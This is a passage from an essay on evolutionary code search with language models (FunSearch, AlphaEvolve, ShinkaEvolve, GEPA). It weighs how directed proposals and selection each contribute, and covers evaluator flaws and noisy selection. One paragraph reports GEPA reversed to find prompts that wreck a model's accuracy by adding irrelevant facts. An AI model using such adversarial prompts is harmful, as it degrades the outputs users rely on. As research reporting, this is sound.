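5. Store the program and its score in the archive, so that it can become a parent later.

If the archive kept only the best program, every later change would start from that program. Most systems therefore divide the archive into "islands", groups of programs that evolve separately and occasionally exchange members. Some also keep the best program of each type, even if another type scores higher. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives program length and code complexity as examples of traits that can define a type.

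### What the model sees

FunSearch gives the model fairly little information. Its prompt contains two earlier programs from one island, sorted by score and labelled v0 and v1, followed by the first line of a v2 for the model to complete. The model doesn't see the scores, but the order shows which program did better, and the obvious way to continue the series is with a better program. People also supply a fixed skeleton. For cap sets, the skeleton builds the set one list of digits at a time, always adding the permitted list with the highest priority. The model writes only the function that sets the priorities.

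Romera-Paredes and colleagues also tried replacing the language model with random edits. These edits inserted operations at random places, deleted each operation with 10% probability, and sometimes swapped one operation for another. The target was a collection of 3,003 vectors that helps in building large cap sets. Two of five runs with the usual language model found the full collection after generating at most about 2.5 million programs, while every run with random edits was still at least 240 vectors short after more than 50 million.

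The random edits were undirected, since the scores had no effect on them. But the researchers had tuned the edits to be able to reproduce some of the best programs FunSearch had already found, which is more help than they could have had on a new problem. Even so, the edits did better than the researchers expected, and the researchers attributed this to the skeleton and the evolutionary process. Much of the improvement therefore doesn't depend on a language model.

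AlphaEvolve gives the model much more information. Its prompts can include exact scores, program output, equations, research papers and instructions from experts, and it can evolve whole files of several hundred lines. A language model can also suggest instructions for the prompt, and the system evolves these instructions in a separate archive. In one example prompt, the current program classifies 86.2% of images correctly and an earlier one 79.6%. The model adds layers to the neural network and a penalty on large weights, and writes that the layers will help the network learn complex features and the penalty will prevent overfitting.

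Sometimes the prompt contains part of the test. The evaluator for matrix multiplication rounded the entries of each solution, and Novikov and colleagues' prompt asked the model to favor entries close to whole numbers. An evolved program then included a penalty for entries far from a whole number or half-integer. The rule for judging solutions had influenced which programs the model wrote, so variation and selection were coupled.

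FunSearch used millions of samples from the model, whereas thousands are enough for AlphaEvolve. Better direction probably explains some of this difference, but AlphaEvolve also uses stronger models and can spend hours testing one program, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the prompt.

### AlphaEvolve's results and ablations

In 2025 AlphaEvolve improved on the best known method for 14 sizes of matrix multiplication. For instance, it found a way to multiply a 4 × 5 matrix by a 5 × 6 matrix using 90 multiplications instead of 93. The team also tried it on more than 50 other mathematical problems, starting from simple or random constructions. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. In 11 dimensions, for example, it found an arrangement of 593 equal spheres that all touch a central one without overlapping, one more than the previous record.

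The scheduling function recovers otherwise unused capacity equal to an average of 0.7% of the computing resources in Google's data centres. Another evolved rule made an important step in training the Gemini models 23% faster on average, which cut total training time by 1%.

To find out which parts of the system mattered, Novikov and colleagues removed them one at a time, a method called ablation. They made five reduced versions for matrix multiplication and tested two of them on the sphere problem as well:

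| Reduced version | What the model loses | Matrix problem | Sphere problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evolution | Earlier results, since every prompt contains the same starting program | Worse | Worse |
| No context | Background on the problem | Worse | Worse |
| No evolved instructions | Instructions that a model has improved during the search | Worse | Not tested |
| Only one function to evolve | The freedom to change the rest of the file | Worse | Not tested |
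| One small model | Help from larger models | Worse | Not tested |

The version without context suggests that guidance from the task description improves the search. The version without evolution shows that even a well-informed model does better when it can build on earlier programs. But removing evolution takes away selected parents, inherited code and new scores all at once. None of the five versions keeps the parents but hides their scores, a test that would show how much the scores themselves direct the changes. Each result is also an average of only three runs.

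Systems of this kind are now widely available. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that matches or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmark problems. In 2026 the Google engineer Tamulevičius announced that AlphaEvolve was generally available on Google Cloud.

### Learning from successes and failures

Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), in *ShinkaEvolve*, set out to reduce the number of programs a search has to test. One change concerns the choice of parents. Each program gets a weight, and its chance of becoming a parent is proportional to that weight:

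weight = s × h

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ(F − M)))

h = 1 / (1 + N)

Here F is the program's score, M is the median score, N is the number of offspring it already has, and λ sets how strongly the score counts. A program at the median with no offspring has s = 0.5 and h = 1, so its weight is 0.5. A much better program with s = 0.9 and four offspring has h = 0.2, so its weight is 0.18. The system therefore becomes less likely to pick a good program after trying several changes to it.

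This formula affects selection, but other parts of ShinkaEvolve affect variation. It can use several language models, and it more often requests changes from those whose earlier changes improved the score. At regular intervals, a model summarises what successful programs have in common, and the system adds the model's recommendations to later prompts. Before testing a new program, ShinkaEvolve compares it with existing ones. If the program is more than 95% similar to one of them, a language model judges whether the difference is meaningful. This filter is a vicarious selector for novelty, although a novel program may still perform poorly.

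One test problem was to fit 26 circles into a square so that their radii had the largest possible sum. ShinkaEvolve beat AlphaEvolve's solution after testing 150 programs. Always using the best program as the parent worked well at first but soon stopped producing improvements, and always using the starting program did worst.

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest case of directed variation, though it was designed mainly to improve the prompts of AI systems rather than code. GEPA runs a system on a few tasks and records everything the system writes, including its reasoning and its use of tools. A language model then uses this record, the scores and any error messages to identify what went wrong and rewrite the prompt. GEPA tests the new prompt on the same few tasks and keeps it for further testing only if the score improves.

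For example, one system answered questions by searching for documents twice. Its original prompt for the second search only told it to write a query from the question and a summary of the first search's results. The evolved prompt adds that the second search should look for what is still missing. If the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the system should search for the region. Random changes to the wording would be very unlikely to produce this advice.

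With the open model Qwen3 8B, GEPA raised the average score on six sets of tasks from 45.2% to 54.9%, using about 3,900 test runs per set. A standard reinforcement-learning method reached 48.9% with 24,000 runs, although it did better than GEPA on competition mathematics. GEPA also showed promise in an early test on code for a specialised AMD processor. Programs written by GPT-4o used an average of 4.25% of the chip's vector capacity when the model could revise each one up to ten times. With GEPA, the average rose to 30.5%.

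Selection still makes a large difference when proposals are this well informed. GEPA keeps any prompt that is the best so far on at least one task, even if another prompt has a higher average. On four of the sets, this raised the average score by 12.4 percentage points, while always revising the prompt with the best average raised it by 6.1. Changes were generated the same way in both versions, so by Gabora's standard, selection explains a good part of the improvement.

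### Where the test influences the variants

The systems give the model different information, but the question for each piece is whether it makes a useful change more likely *because* the change is useful for this task.

| What influences the change | Example | Does it direct the variation? |
|---|---|---|
| High-scoring parents | Two good programs in the prompt | Not by itself, because this is inheritance |
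| The model's training | Familiarity with code that works | Only in combination with information about the task |
| The task description | A request for entries close to whole numbers | Yes |
| Expert hints | Relevant equations or research papers | Yes, if they reflect what the test rewards |
| Scores or rankings | The labels v0 and v1 | Yes |
| Failure reports | Compiler errors in GEPA | Yes |
| Lessons from earlier rounds | ShinkaEvolve's recommendations | Yes |
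| The choice of model | More requests to models that have done well | Yes |

The first two rows are the easiest to get wrong. As in the learning-rate search, good parents make good offspring likelier even when the changes are random. If the model had no information about the task, its training would bias it, like a loaded coin, toward the same kinds of code whatever the evaluator rewarded. Once the prompt describes the task, the model can use that training to predict which changes are likely to help, so it favors different changes on different tasks.

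People can also pass on information about the test, as the experts in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* did when they adjusted AlphaEvolve's constraints and rewards. An engineer can read the failed programs and rewrite the task description, which is a slower version of what GEPA does automatically.

Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's goal, so that it looked for prompts that made a model do worse without contradicting the task. GEPA added irrelevant facts, such as that honey never spoils, and accuracy on competition mathematics fell from 76% to 10%. The method could evidently adapt to the opposite goal, but reversing the goal changed both the proposals and the selection, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed to the drop.

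These searches are therefore directed. They aren't strictly random either, because a language model is far more likely to write some changes than others, although it usually chooses its words partly by chance. They are still blind in the sense of "unjustified", because even a well-informed change can fail. For example, GEPA can combine parts of two successful prompts, but the version that does this scored 28.2% with Qwen3 8B on a test of following instructions, well below the original prompt's 36.9%.

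### What makes a model good at searching

If the direction of changes matters, some models should search better than others when everything else stays the same. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, tested this with 15 language models, mostly from 2024, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and several versions of Llama and Mistral. They used two tasks of each of four types:

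- finding the shortest route through 30 or 60 cities
- writing prompts for summarising dialogue or simplifying text
- finding equations that describe an oscillating object
- writing rules for packing boxes

On each task, every model started with the same candidates, and the system drew parents from the top 20% in the same way for all models. The prompt contained these parents, their scores and a request for something better. The researchers ran each model twice on each task, for 30 generations per run, which produced about 72,000 candidates in total. Only half of the tasks involved evolving program code, whereas *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) concentrates on coding agents.

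Models that solved the tasks well without evolution usually also did well with it, but there were clear exceptions. On a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-4o averaged 53.3 without evolution and 77.4 with it. A Mistral model with 24 billion weights averaged 42.8 without evolution but 81.6 with it, the highest final score of any model.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that strong searchers are "local refiners", which make frequent small improvements and gradually narrow their search to a promising area. Weak searchers keep jumping between very different candidates, occasionally find something better and then stall. Classical evolutionary searches with random mutation often go long periods without progress between rare large gains.

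Part of the evidence comes from the local refinement rate, the share of a model's valid candidates that beat the parents in its prompt. Models with a rate one standard deviation higher finished about half a standard deviation higher, after controlling for their ability without evolution and the size of their changes. Including the rate increased the explained variation in final results from 20% to 37%. Large changes were also associated with poor results, but this association almost disappeared after controlling for the refinement rate.

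A high refinement rate doesn't prove that changes are directed, because small changes succeed more often than large ones even when they're random. If a learning rate is somewhat too low, raising or lowering it by 5% at random will improve it about half the time, while multiplying or dividing it by 100 will usually make it worse. But the refinement rate still mattered after allowing for the size of changes, so the better models probably chose better changes as well as smaller ones.

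The measure is also a little circular, since a search that often improves on its parents will tend to end with a good score. The researchers therefore had a second model, with similar basic ability but worse at refining, write some of the candidates. As it wrote a larger share of them, results got steadily worse on a route task and a packing task, and less consistently so on a prompt task. This is better evidence that refinement causes the improvement, but the researchers acknowledge that the two models may have differed in other ways.

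Novel candidates didn't lead to better results overall. They made a new best score more likely only when the search was already concentrating on a small area. But staying close to good candidates has a drawback. In a test on ten programming contests, ShinkaEvolve started with strong programs and improved them by an average of 2.3%, but often stayed close to the original approach. Lange and colleagues compared the results with the best human solutions and found ample room for improvement on many of the problems.

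### Is a model's knowledge stored blind trial?

Campbell could accept all this. On his view of shortcuts, a language model can guess well because people tried many programs and kept the ones that worked.

The first part of this history is plausible, because language models learn from text and code that people have written and kept, and much of it records solutions that survived testing. Like one of Stein and Lipton's preadaptations, knowledge that a model acquired by predicting this text can later help it improve a program. But the selection was loose, since people also publish and keep code that doesn't work.

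The difficulty comes in the next step, when the model learns from the text. Gradient descent adjusts the model's weights so that it better predicts what comes next in a passage, so the changes are directed, as they are in population-based training.

Gradient descent is very different from blind trial, as a rough calculation shows. A small step in a random direction is as likely to increase the loss as to reduce it. In a model with n weights, such a step typically changes the loss about 1/√n as much as a step of the same length along the gradient. With a billion weights, that is about 1/30,000 as much. Random steps could in principle train a small network, but large language models didn't get their knowledge that way.

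Later training often involves trials. In reinforcement learning, a model can produce several answers to a question, and a program scores them. This is closer to Campbell's account, but training then uses gradients again to make high-scoring answers more likely. Blind trials are therefore only part of the process that leads from past human work to the model's guesses.

How people discovered a method doesn't determine how the method works. A surveyor who calculates a river's width from two angles and a baseline hasn't tried out different widths, however people discovered trigonometry. A defender could reply that people had to discover gradient descent, perhaps by blind trial, and AutoML-Zero did find it by making undirected changes to programs, but that doesn't make gradient descent itself blind.

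Campbell's claim was about genuine increases in knowledge, and his defenders' best answer is that training only transfers existing knowledge. If a programmer discovers a sorting method by trial and a model learns it from a textbook, knowledge increased when the programmer discovered the method. It increases again when the model generates a new program and the evaluator shows that it works. Both increases involve trying something that could have failed, and gradient descent only transfers knowledge from one to the other.

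This answer works well when the model learns something that a person already knew and wrote down, but less well when training finds a pattern that nobody had described. Suppose people label thousands of photographs as dogs or cats, and a network learns to label new ones correctly. The labels are human knowledge, but nobody could have written down the rule that turns millions of pixels into the right answer. The network learned such a rule mostly through calculated steps.

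A defender of Campbell's claim can still point out that any of these steps might have failed, since training usually estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples, and a step that helps with those may make others worse. But this supports the claim only if "blind" means unjustified. If it means undirected, a language model gained some of its knowledge through a long stretch of learning that wasn't blind.

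## Does directing the variation give better results?

Code evolution directs its variation, but that alone doesn't make it more successful. Guidance can be wrong, and even sensible guidance can confine a search to familiar ideas when an unfamiliar one would work better. The value of guidance also depends on how much information a failed trial provides.

### A string of 100 bits

Suppose a search has to find a hidden string of 100 bits, and the evaluator scores each guess by its number of correct bits. The search starts from a random string, with about 50 wrong bits, and keeps any change that raises the score.

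A standard form of random mutation flips each bit with a probability of 1/100. For a string of n bits and a probability of 1/n, the average number of trials is roughly

e × n × ln n − 1.89 × n

where e is about 2.718 and ln is the natural logarithm. With some smaller terms added, this comes to about 1,070 trials for 100 bits. Many of them are wasted. The program leaves the string unchanged 37% of the time, and it sometimes breaks a correct bit while repairing a wrong one. When only one wrong bit remains, the program has to flip that bit and none of the other 99, which takes about 270 trials on average.

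| How the search makes its next guess | Directed? | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| Flips each bit with a probability of 1/100 | No | About 1,070 on average |
| Flips one bit, chosen at random | No | About 450 on average |
| Flips each bit in turn | No | At most 101 |
| Already has the answer | Completely | 1 |

Flipping each bit in turn is about ten times as fast as random mutation, even though the order of the flips doesn't depend on which bits are wrong. So when a directed search beats random mutation, some of the gain may come from wasting fewer trials.

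Guidance usually gives only part of the answer. If the search starts from a hint with 10 wrong bits, flipping one random bit at a time takes about 290 trials, compared with 450 without a hint. Starting from a hint with 90 wrong bits takes about 510. Bad guidance adds few trials here because selection corrects the string one bit at a time.

A searcher could also choose guesses whose scores reveal several bits at once, but no searcher can guarantee success in 15 trials from the scores alone. Each score has 101 possible values, so 15 scores can distinguish at most 101¹⁵ strings, or about 1.16 × 10³⁰, and there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible strings, or about 1.27 × 10³⁰.

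Guidance matters far more if the evaluator gives a zero to every guess except the correct string. A failed guess then rules out only that one string. At a billion guesses per second, finding the correct string among all 2¹⁰⁰ would take about 20 trillion years on average. But if the searcher has the good hint and knows that exactly 10 of its bits are wrong, only about 17 trillion strings remain, and checking them all takes less than five hours.

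### What the no-free-lunch theorem implies

In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved the no-free-lunch theorem that Simonton cites. They showed that all search methods that never repeat a candidate do equally well when their results are averaged over every possible way of scoring candidates.

Strings of two bits show why. There are four such strings, so if an evaluator marks each one good or bad, there are 16 possible evaluators. Suppose a search tries 00 and finds that it is good. Eight of the 16 evaluators fit this result, and of those, four mark 01 as good, four mark 10 as good and four mark 11 as good. The first result therefore gives no reason to try one of the remaining strings before another.

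So guidance can help on some problems only if it hurts on others. Flipping the 100 bits one at a time works because every corrected bit adds one to the score. If someone shuffled the scores randomly among all the strings, the same method would do no better than guessing.

Guidance may still help in practice despite the theorem, because people don't face all possible problems equally often. For strings of 100 bits, there are 2 to the power of 2¹⁰⁰ ways to label every string good or bad, and programs of up to a megabyte can express at most about 2 to the power of 8 million of them. Nearly all the evaluators that the theorem averages over are therefore too long for anyone to write down. In the problems that people do write down, similar candidates often have similar scores. A language model trained on human work may be biased in a useful direction on these problems, but experiments are needed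 to find out whether it is.

The theorem also doesn't support random mutation in particular, because it compares methods that never test the same string twice, and random mutation often does.

### Withholding the task description

*Blind Variation, Selective Retention* (Xu, Zou and colleagues, 2026), which takes its name and method from Campbell, tested whether language models have better ideas when they get less information about the task. In one task, the aim was to rank genes by how strongly their activity forms a spatial pattern in a slice of tissue. A vague version of the description referred only to samples on a grid and features to rank by how organised their variation was. Given a description like this, the model searched the research literature and picked one mechanism to borrow. It then received the full description and turned the idea into code, which the evaluator scored.

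The researchers tested five models on 12 tasks from biology, neuroscience, machine learning and spacecraft navigation, with 112 proposals per model on each task. They measured creativity with a version of Simonton's formula, which multiplies an idea's originality, utility and non-obviousness. The evaluator supplied the utility score, and other language models judged how often the same idea recurred and how strongly existing knowledge suggested it would work.

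In the table, creativity and utility are averages for the top 1% of proposals, or about one from each batch of 112. The other two columns cover all proposals, and the figures after ± are standard errors.

| Method | Creativity | Utility | Originality | Non-obviousness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague description | 0.530 ± 0.043 | 0.571 ± 0.041 | 0.955 ± 0.002 | 0.713 ± 0.012 |
| Same prompt, full description | 0.462 ± 0.045 | 0.524 ± 0.043 | 0.926 ± 0.004 | 0.609 ± 0.015 |
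| Prompt asking for analogies | 0.429 ± 0.049 | 0.508 ± 0.050 | 0.914 ± 0.007 | 0.492 ± 0.037 |
| Prompt asking for the most helpful papers | 0.117 ± 0.025 | 0.530 ± 0.050 | 0.598 ± 0.020 | 0.104 ± 0.015 |

The vague description clearly made ideas rarer and less obvious. Its effect on their usefulness is much less certain, because the utility gap of 0.047 is only about one standard error. The last row is also some evidence against the idea that creative ideas score better, since asking for the most helpful papers produced less than a quarter of the creativity but almost the same utility. These figures give an engineer who only wants a high score little reason to withhold anything.

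The gain in non-obviousness is partly built into the method. An idea counts as obvious if existing knowledge suggests it will work on the task, and a model that hasn't seen the full description is less able to choose ideas for that reason. But human experts also rated the ideas from the vague description as less obvious. Among ideas that beat the best existing method, these averaged 3.64 out of 5 for non-obviousness, compared with 2.97 for those from the prompt asking for analogies.

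Withholding information could sometimes raise the best score too, because a detailed description may draw every attempt towards the same few ideas. Suppose, with invented figures, that the best idea is an unusual one that makes up 2% of proposals from a vague description but only 0.5% from a full one. The chance that 112 proposals include it at least once is 90% in the first case and 43% in the second. This argument works only if the best idea is unusual. Xu and colleagues prove a similar result, but they have to assume that the more useful ideas are less closely associated with the task description. Under that assumption, hiding the description helps because the description steers proposals away from the more useful ideas.

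The models' variation was also far from blind in the biologist's sense, because the models still had their general knowledge, could search the literature and had rough information about the task. The experiment reduced the coupling between variation and selection but didn't remove it, so it can't show how undirected variation would have performed.

For retention, the researchers trained another language model to screen proposals before the evaluator tested them. When this screener discarded half the proposals, it kept 82% of the most useful 5%, whereas discarding at random would keep about 50%. It is a vicarious selector of the kind Campbell described, because its knowledge came from earlier trials. But it learned from 40,733 scored proposals on the same 12 tasks, or about 3,400 per task.

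The team then added the vague descriptions and the screener to SimpleTES, an existing search system, and got better final scores on all five tasks they tried. A method borrowed from the physics of superconductors raised the score on one task, finding anomalies in tables of data, from 0.629 to 0.679. The new system also needed fewer tests to match the old one, but this count seems to leave out the tests that trained the screener. The training data for a typical task was about twice as large as a full search, which generated only 1,600 proposals. The researchers also tried each addition alone on two tasks, and the vague descriptions improved the final score without the screener. This is some evidence that vague descriptions can help a longer search.

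### Keeping the guidance and removing selection

Another way to judge the value of guidance is to keep it and remove most of the evolution. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares elaborate systems with two simple methods. The first, independent sampling, draws many programs from a language model with the same prompt and keeps the best. The second, a sequential method, generates a batch of programs, randomly picks some of those that ran without errors, and puts them in the prompt for the next batch. Among the programs that ran, one with a high score is therefore no more likely to become a parent than one with a low score.

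| Problems | Elaborate system | Independent sampling did at least as well on | Sequential method did at least as well on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 mathematical bounds | ShinkaEvolve | 4 | 6 |
| 10 machine-learning competitions | AIDE | 2 | 6 |
| 10 combinatorial optimisation problems | ShinkaEvolve | 8 | 8 |

For the mathematical bounds, each method had a budget of $20 per problem. Against ShinkaEvolve, independent sampling won on two problems, tied on two and lost on five, while the sequential method won on four, tied on two and lost on three. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, and a second might have changed some of these results. They are still surprising, because ShinkaEvolve has dozens of settings and independent sampling has none of its own.

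Independent sampling did badly in the machine-learning competitions, where each method had 24 hours to build a prediction program. The sequential method did about as well as AIDE, a system designed for such competitions. Seeing earlier programs seems to help on these tasks, even when the method doesn't favour the better ones. In combinatorial optimisation, each method could generate only 50 programs per problem. Gideoni and colleagues suggest ShinkaEvolve may have lost there because it builds programs strictly one after another, which can commit it to a poor approach early.

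Both simple methods use the same kind of language model and task description as the elaborate systems, so these results are not clear evidence for blind search. The simple methods keep the directed generator but remove selection by score during the search, using the score only at the end to choose the winner. The FunSearch researchers instead kept the evolutionary process and replaced the language model with random edits, and their results fell well short even with 20 times as many programs. The two experiments used different problems, but together they suggest that a good generator often matters more than a good way of choosing parents.

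Selection during the search can still matter. AlphaEvolve did worse on matrix multiplication when its developers removed evolution. On the sphere problem in 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found 593 spheres, while both simple methods found 438 and ShinkaEvolve found 402. AlphaEvolve probably had a larger budget and more expert knowledge, so evolution may not be the reason for its lead.

Expert knowledge made a difference in a more controlled test, where only the prompt changed. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for packing 26 circles into a square includes advice. For example, it suggests placing circles at the corners and says to use a particular optimisation package. ShinkaEvolve found its best known result in all three runs with this prompt, but in only one of three with a minimal prompt. Three runs per prompt is a very small sample.

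On the problem of lowering a bound in an uncertainty inequality, a change made by people helped more than any of the searches. AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods all lowered the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. The researchers then reformulated the problem so that the numbers a program produced could represent a wider class of functions and were easier to optimise. With the same budget, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods then reached 0.3482, roughly 20 times the gain under the old formulation. People's choice of what to search mattered more than how the program searched it, as in architecture search, where random search often came close to more elaborate methods. The reformulation was itself a directed change if the people who made it count as part of the search.

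### One long search or many short ones

Pirazzini and Lange (2026), in *Discovering Practical Algorithms for Least Squares Using Language Models*, varied the amount of inheritance while keeping the budget at 200 programs. Least squares is the standard way to fit a linear formula to data, and they wanted the fastest code that reached a set accuracy. They compared one ShinkaEvolve run of 200 programs with two runs of 100, five of 40 and ten of 20, each starting from scratch, and with 200 independent samples.

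On one task, the single long run produced code 1.71 times as fast as the starting program, while independent sampling reached 1.48. On another, the long run's code was 1.15 times as fast as the best independent sample and 1.23 times as fast as the best result from two runs of 100, so evolution in two runs did worse than independent sampling. Inheritance doesn't easily explain this, so chance probably accounts for part of these differences, and the long run has a modest advantage at best.

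The prompt made a bigger difference. The researchers repeated the independent sampling with a much barer prompt and a more basic starting program, and none of the 200 samples improved on the starting program in either task. They changed the prompt and the starting program together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. But the model evidently needed information about the task to make any progress, while evolution added perhaps 15% to the speed.

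The researchers also compared code evolution with ordinary tuning, in which people list the options and a program searches through the combinations. One tuner drew 200 combinations at random, and another used earlier scores to choose each new combination. Code evolution beat both, though its advantage was modest when experts had chosen the options well. Applying the score-guided tuner to an evolved program sped it up by another factor of 1.11. The language model could replace one algorithm with another, while the tuner was better at finding exact values for the numbers in the algorithm.

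### Models that need few trials

Most of the models in these comparisons are no longer the strongest available, and newer models seem to be improving quickly at choosing what to try. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended research tasks typical of AI development. Each model had to design experiments, interpret the results and decide what to do next. The researchers recruited 24 experts and used the best human attempt on each task as the standard. A model that reaches the same score with half the computation for experiments counts as twice as good.

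Between 2023 and December 2025, the leading models' efficiency on this measure doubled about every 14 months. Since then it has doubled about every three months (95% confidence interval: 1.7 to 5.0 months). Choosing an experiment based on earlier results is directed variation, so the benefits of direction are evidently growing. But the test compares models with experts rather than with an undirected search, so it doesn't show how many trials direction saves in total.

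Models do less well when they have to judge ideas without running experiments. Anthropic built a test called TASTE from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and asked models which proposal in each pair experienced researchers had preferred. The best model agreed with the researchers about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Human researchers agree with the test's answers about 77% of the time, so these judgments aren't easy for people either. The test measures only agreement with researchers, because nobody knows which proposals would have led to better results.

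Models can now solve open problems in mathematics with very little visible search. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented new results from an internal version of its Astra model. Finding all ten solutions would have cost a customer roughly $2,000. The model then wrote each argument in Lean, a language that lets computers check proofs.

In October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts in which an unreleased model solved or made progress on 372 problems. OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch (2026) reports in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, the model had worked on about 4,000 problems, most of them with a single prompt.

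Searching for a proof is close to searching for a string when only the complete string scores, because an argument with a missing step proves nothing. Blind variation has no chance in such a space, since even an alphabet of 50 symbols allows about 10³⁴⁰ texts of 200 symbols, and most proofs are much longer. The model's success must therefore come mainly from knowledge and reasoning that direct it towards plausible arguments. But it made no progress on about nine in ten problems, so its attempts were still blind in Campbell's later sense of "unjustified".

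A single prompt can also involve many trials, because a model can try and abandon many approaches in its reasoning before it writes an answer. Stein and Lipton suggest that scientists do the same without anyone seeing their failures. It is also unclear whether selecting and combining partial proofs would have solved more problems, without an evolutionary search on the same problems for comparison. Gideoni and colleagues mention a relevant result from Tsoukalas and colleagues, who found that a very simple form of code evolution was competitive with AlphaEvolve at proving open theorems.

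### Guidance towards the wrong score

Even good guidance depends on the evaluator, as a search for quantum error-correcting codes shows. These codes protect information in a quantum computer by spreading k qubits of information over n physical qubits. A code's distance, d, is the smallest number of physical qubits on which errors can corrupt the information without being detected. A good code stores a lot of information and has a large distance, so researchers often compare codes by k × d² / n.

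Cruz-Benito, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search*, used language models to rewrite programs that generate these codes. To find out what the language models contributed, they also ran a genetic algorithm that made random edits to the same kind of program, such as changing a number or duplicating a block of instructions. They scored each method by summing the highest k it reached at each of eight grid sizes.

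| Search | Candidates tested | Total k |
|---|---|---|
| Random codes | 80,000 | 299 |
| Genetic algorithm that changes the codes directly | 80,000 | 703 |
| Genetic algorithm that edits programs | 14,000 | 1,037 |
| Language model that edits programs | 213,000 | 704 |

By this measure, random edits to programs beat the language model by 47% with less than a tenth of the tests. But every code the winning algorithm settled on had a distance of 2 or less, too small to correct even one error. The language models' programs produced some codes with a distance of 12.

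The comparison shows that undirected edits and selection can be very efficient when the edits apply to a well-chosen kind of program. It does not show that only a language model can find good codes, because the genetic algorithm received no information about distance and maximised exactly what its evaluator rewarded. Cruz-Benito and colleagues warn against drawing further conclusions, since the budgets also differed greatly.

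The language models' evaluator did include distance, but in the first three of the team's five searches it used an estimate that could be up to 12 times the true distance. For one code with n = 360 and k = 40, the estimate was 24 and the true distance was 2. The estimate gives this code a figure of merit of 64, more than five times that of a well-known code the team used as a benchmark, while the true distance gives about 0.4.

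This error undermined the gains from good guidance. In the first search, the code with the highest k kept its two variables in separate formulas. The language model wrote a new strategy to generate more codes of this kind, and the score rose by 40%. According to the researchers, the genetic algorithm's edits could not have produced a step like this. But they later calculated the distances exactly and found that every code in that family had a distance of 2 or 4, so none could correct more than one error.

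## Does selection keep what was wanted?

The evaluator in the search for quantum codes measured the wrong thing. An evaluator that measures the right thing can still be so imprecise that a candidate wins by luck. These failures need different remedies, because a lucky winner's score will usually fall when an engineer tests it again, but a candidate that exploits a flaw in the test will get the same high score every time.

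### Why the winner's score is too high

Suppose an engineer tests 50 candidates once each and keeps the one with the highest score. Each score x is the candidate's true quality q plus a measurement error e:

x = q + e

Suppose also that true quality has a standard deviation of 2 points, that the error has a standard deviation of 4 points and averages zero, and that both follow a bell curve and are independent.

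1. The variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add up. The scores therefore have a variance of 2² + 4² = 20, and a standard deviation of 4.47.
2. The highest of 50 values from a bell curve is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean. The winner's score is therefore about 2.25 × 4.47 = 10 points above average.
3. Real differences supply only 4 of the 20 units of variance, so on average only a fifth of a candidate's lead is real. The winner is really about 2 points above average, and the other 8 points are luck.

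A score 10 points above average could come from an exceptional candidate or from an ordinary one with a lucky test result. Test errors vary more than quality does here, so luck explains most of the 10-point lead.

In general, if σ_q and σ_e are the two standard deviations and z is the figure from step 2, the winner's real lead is

z × σ_q² / √(σ_q² + σ_e²)

Selection still helps, because the winner is better than average. But with perfect measurement the engineer would have gained 4.5 points instead of 2. The table shows the effect of more candidates or more tests.

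| Candidates | Tests of each | Winner's apparent lead | Winner's real lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 10.1 | 2.0 |
| 200 | 1 | 12.3 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 14.5 | 2.9 |
| 50 | 4 | 6.4 | 3.2 |
| 50 | 16 | 5.0 | 4.0 |

Testing 50 candidates four times each takes 200 tests and finds a better winner than testing 1,000 candidates once each. It also gives a less impressive score, so an engineer who judges a search by its best score would prefer the worse method.

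Lucky scores do more harm when later candidates build on earlier ones, because a lucky candidate's offspring inherit its program but not its score. The age limit in regularized evolution seems to reduce this problem.

### Noise in a real search

Gideoni and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared searches for scaffolds, which are programs that answer a question through a series of calls to a language model. The scaffolds used a small model, GPT-4.1 nano, to answer questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition. ShinkaEvolve, independent sampling and an older system called ADAS each chose a scaffold by its accuracy on the 30 questions from 2024, asking each question three times. The researchers then tested the chosen scaffolds on the 2025 questions.

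Accuracy fell by more than 10% for all three winners. The researchers also tried majority voting, which asks the model the same question five or ten times and takes the most common answer. Its accuracy fell by only about 5%, and it beat every scaffold the searches had found on the 2025 questions. Nobody had selected majority voting for its score on the 2024 questions, so its drop roughly shows how much harder the 2025 questions were. Much of the rest of the winners' drop probably comes from selecting scaffolds that had scored well by luck.

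Further tests support this explanation. When the researchers evaluated the scaffolds ten times instead of three, the winners were less accurate on the 2024 questions than they had been during the searches. Independent sampling's apparent lead over ShinkaEvolve also disappeared. ShinkaEvolve's scaffold had a 0.49 probability of beating the one found by independent sampling.

Gideoni and colleagues estimate that an engineer would have to ask each question more than 60 times to reduce the noise to a standard deviation of half a point. Noise shrinks with the square root of the number of repetitions, so asking three times leaves a standard deviation of a little over 2 points. By the same reasoning as above, if 50 scaffolds were all equally good, the best score among them would be about 5 points too high.

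Their repair is to test every scaffold briefly and then test the top 20% again with more repetitions. This costs about half as much as testing all of them thoroughly. They also replace the average score with the chance that one run of a scaffold beats one run of each of its rivals. Suppose one scaffold always gets 20% of questions right, while another gets 12% nine times out of ten and 100% the tenth time. The second has the higher average, 20.8%, but it usually loses. (Someone who plans to run a scaffold thousands of times might still reasonably prefer the higher average.)

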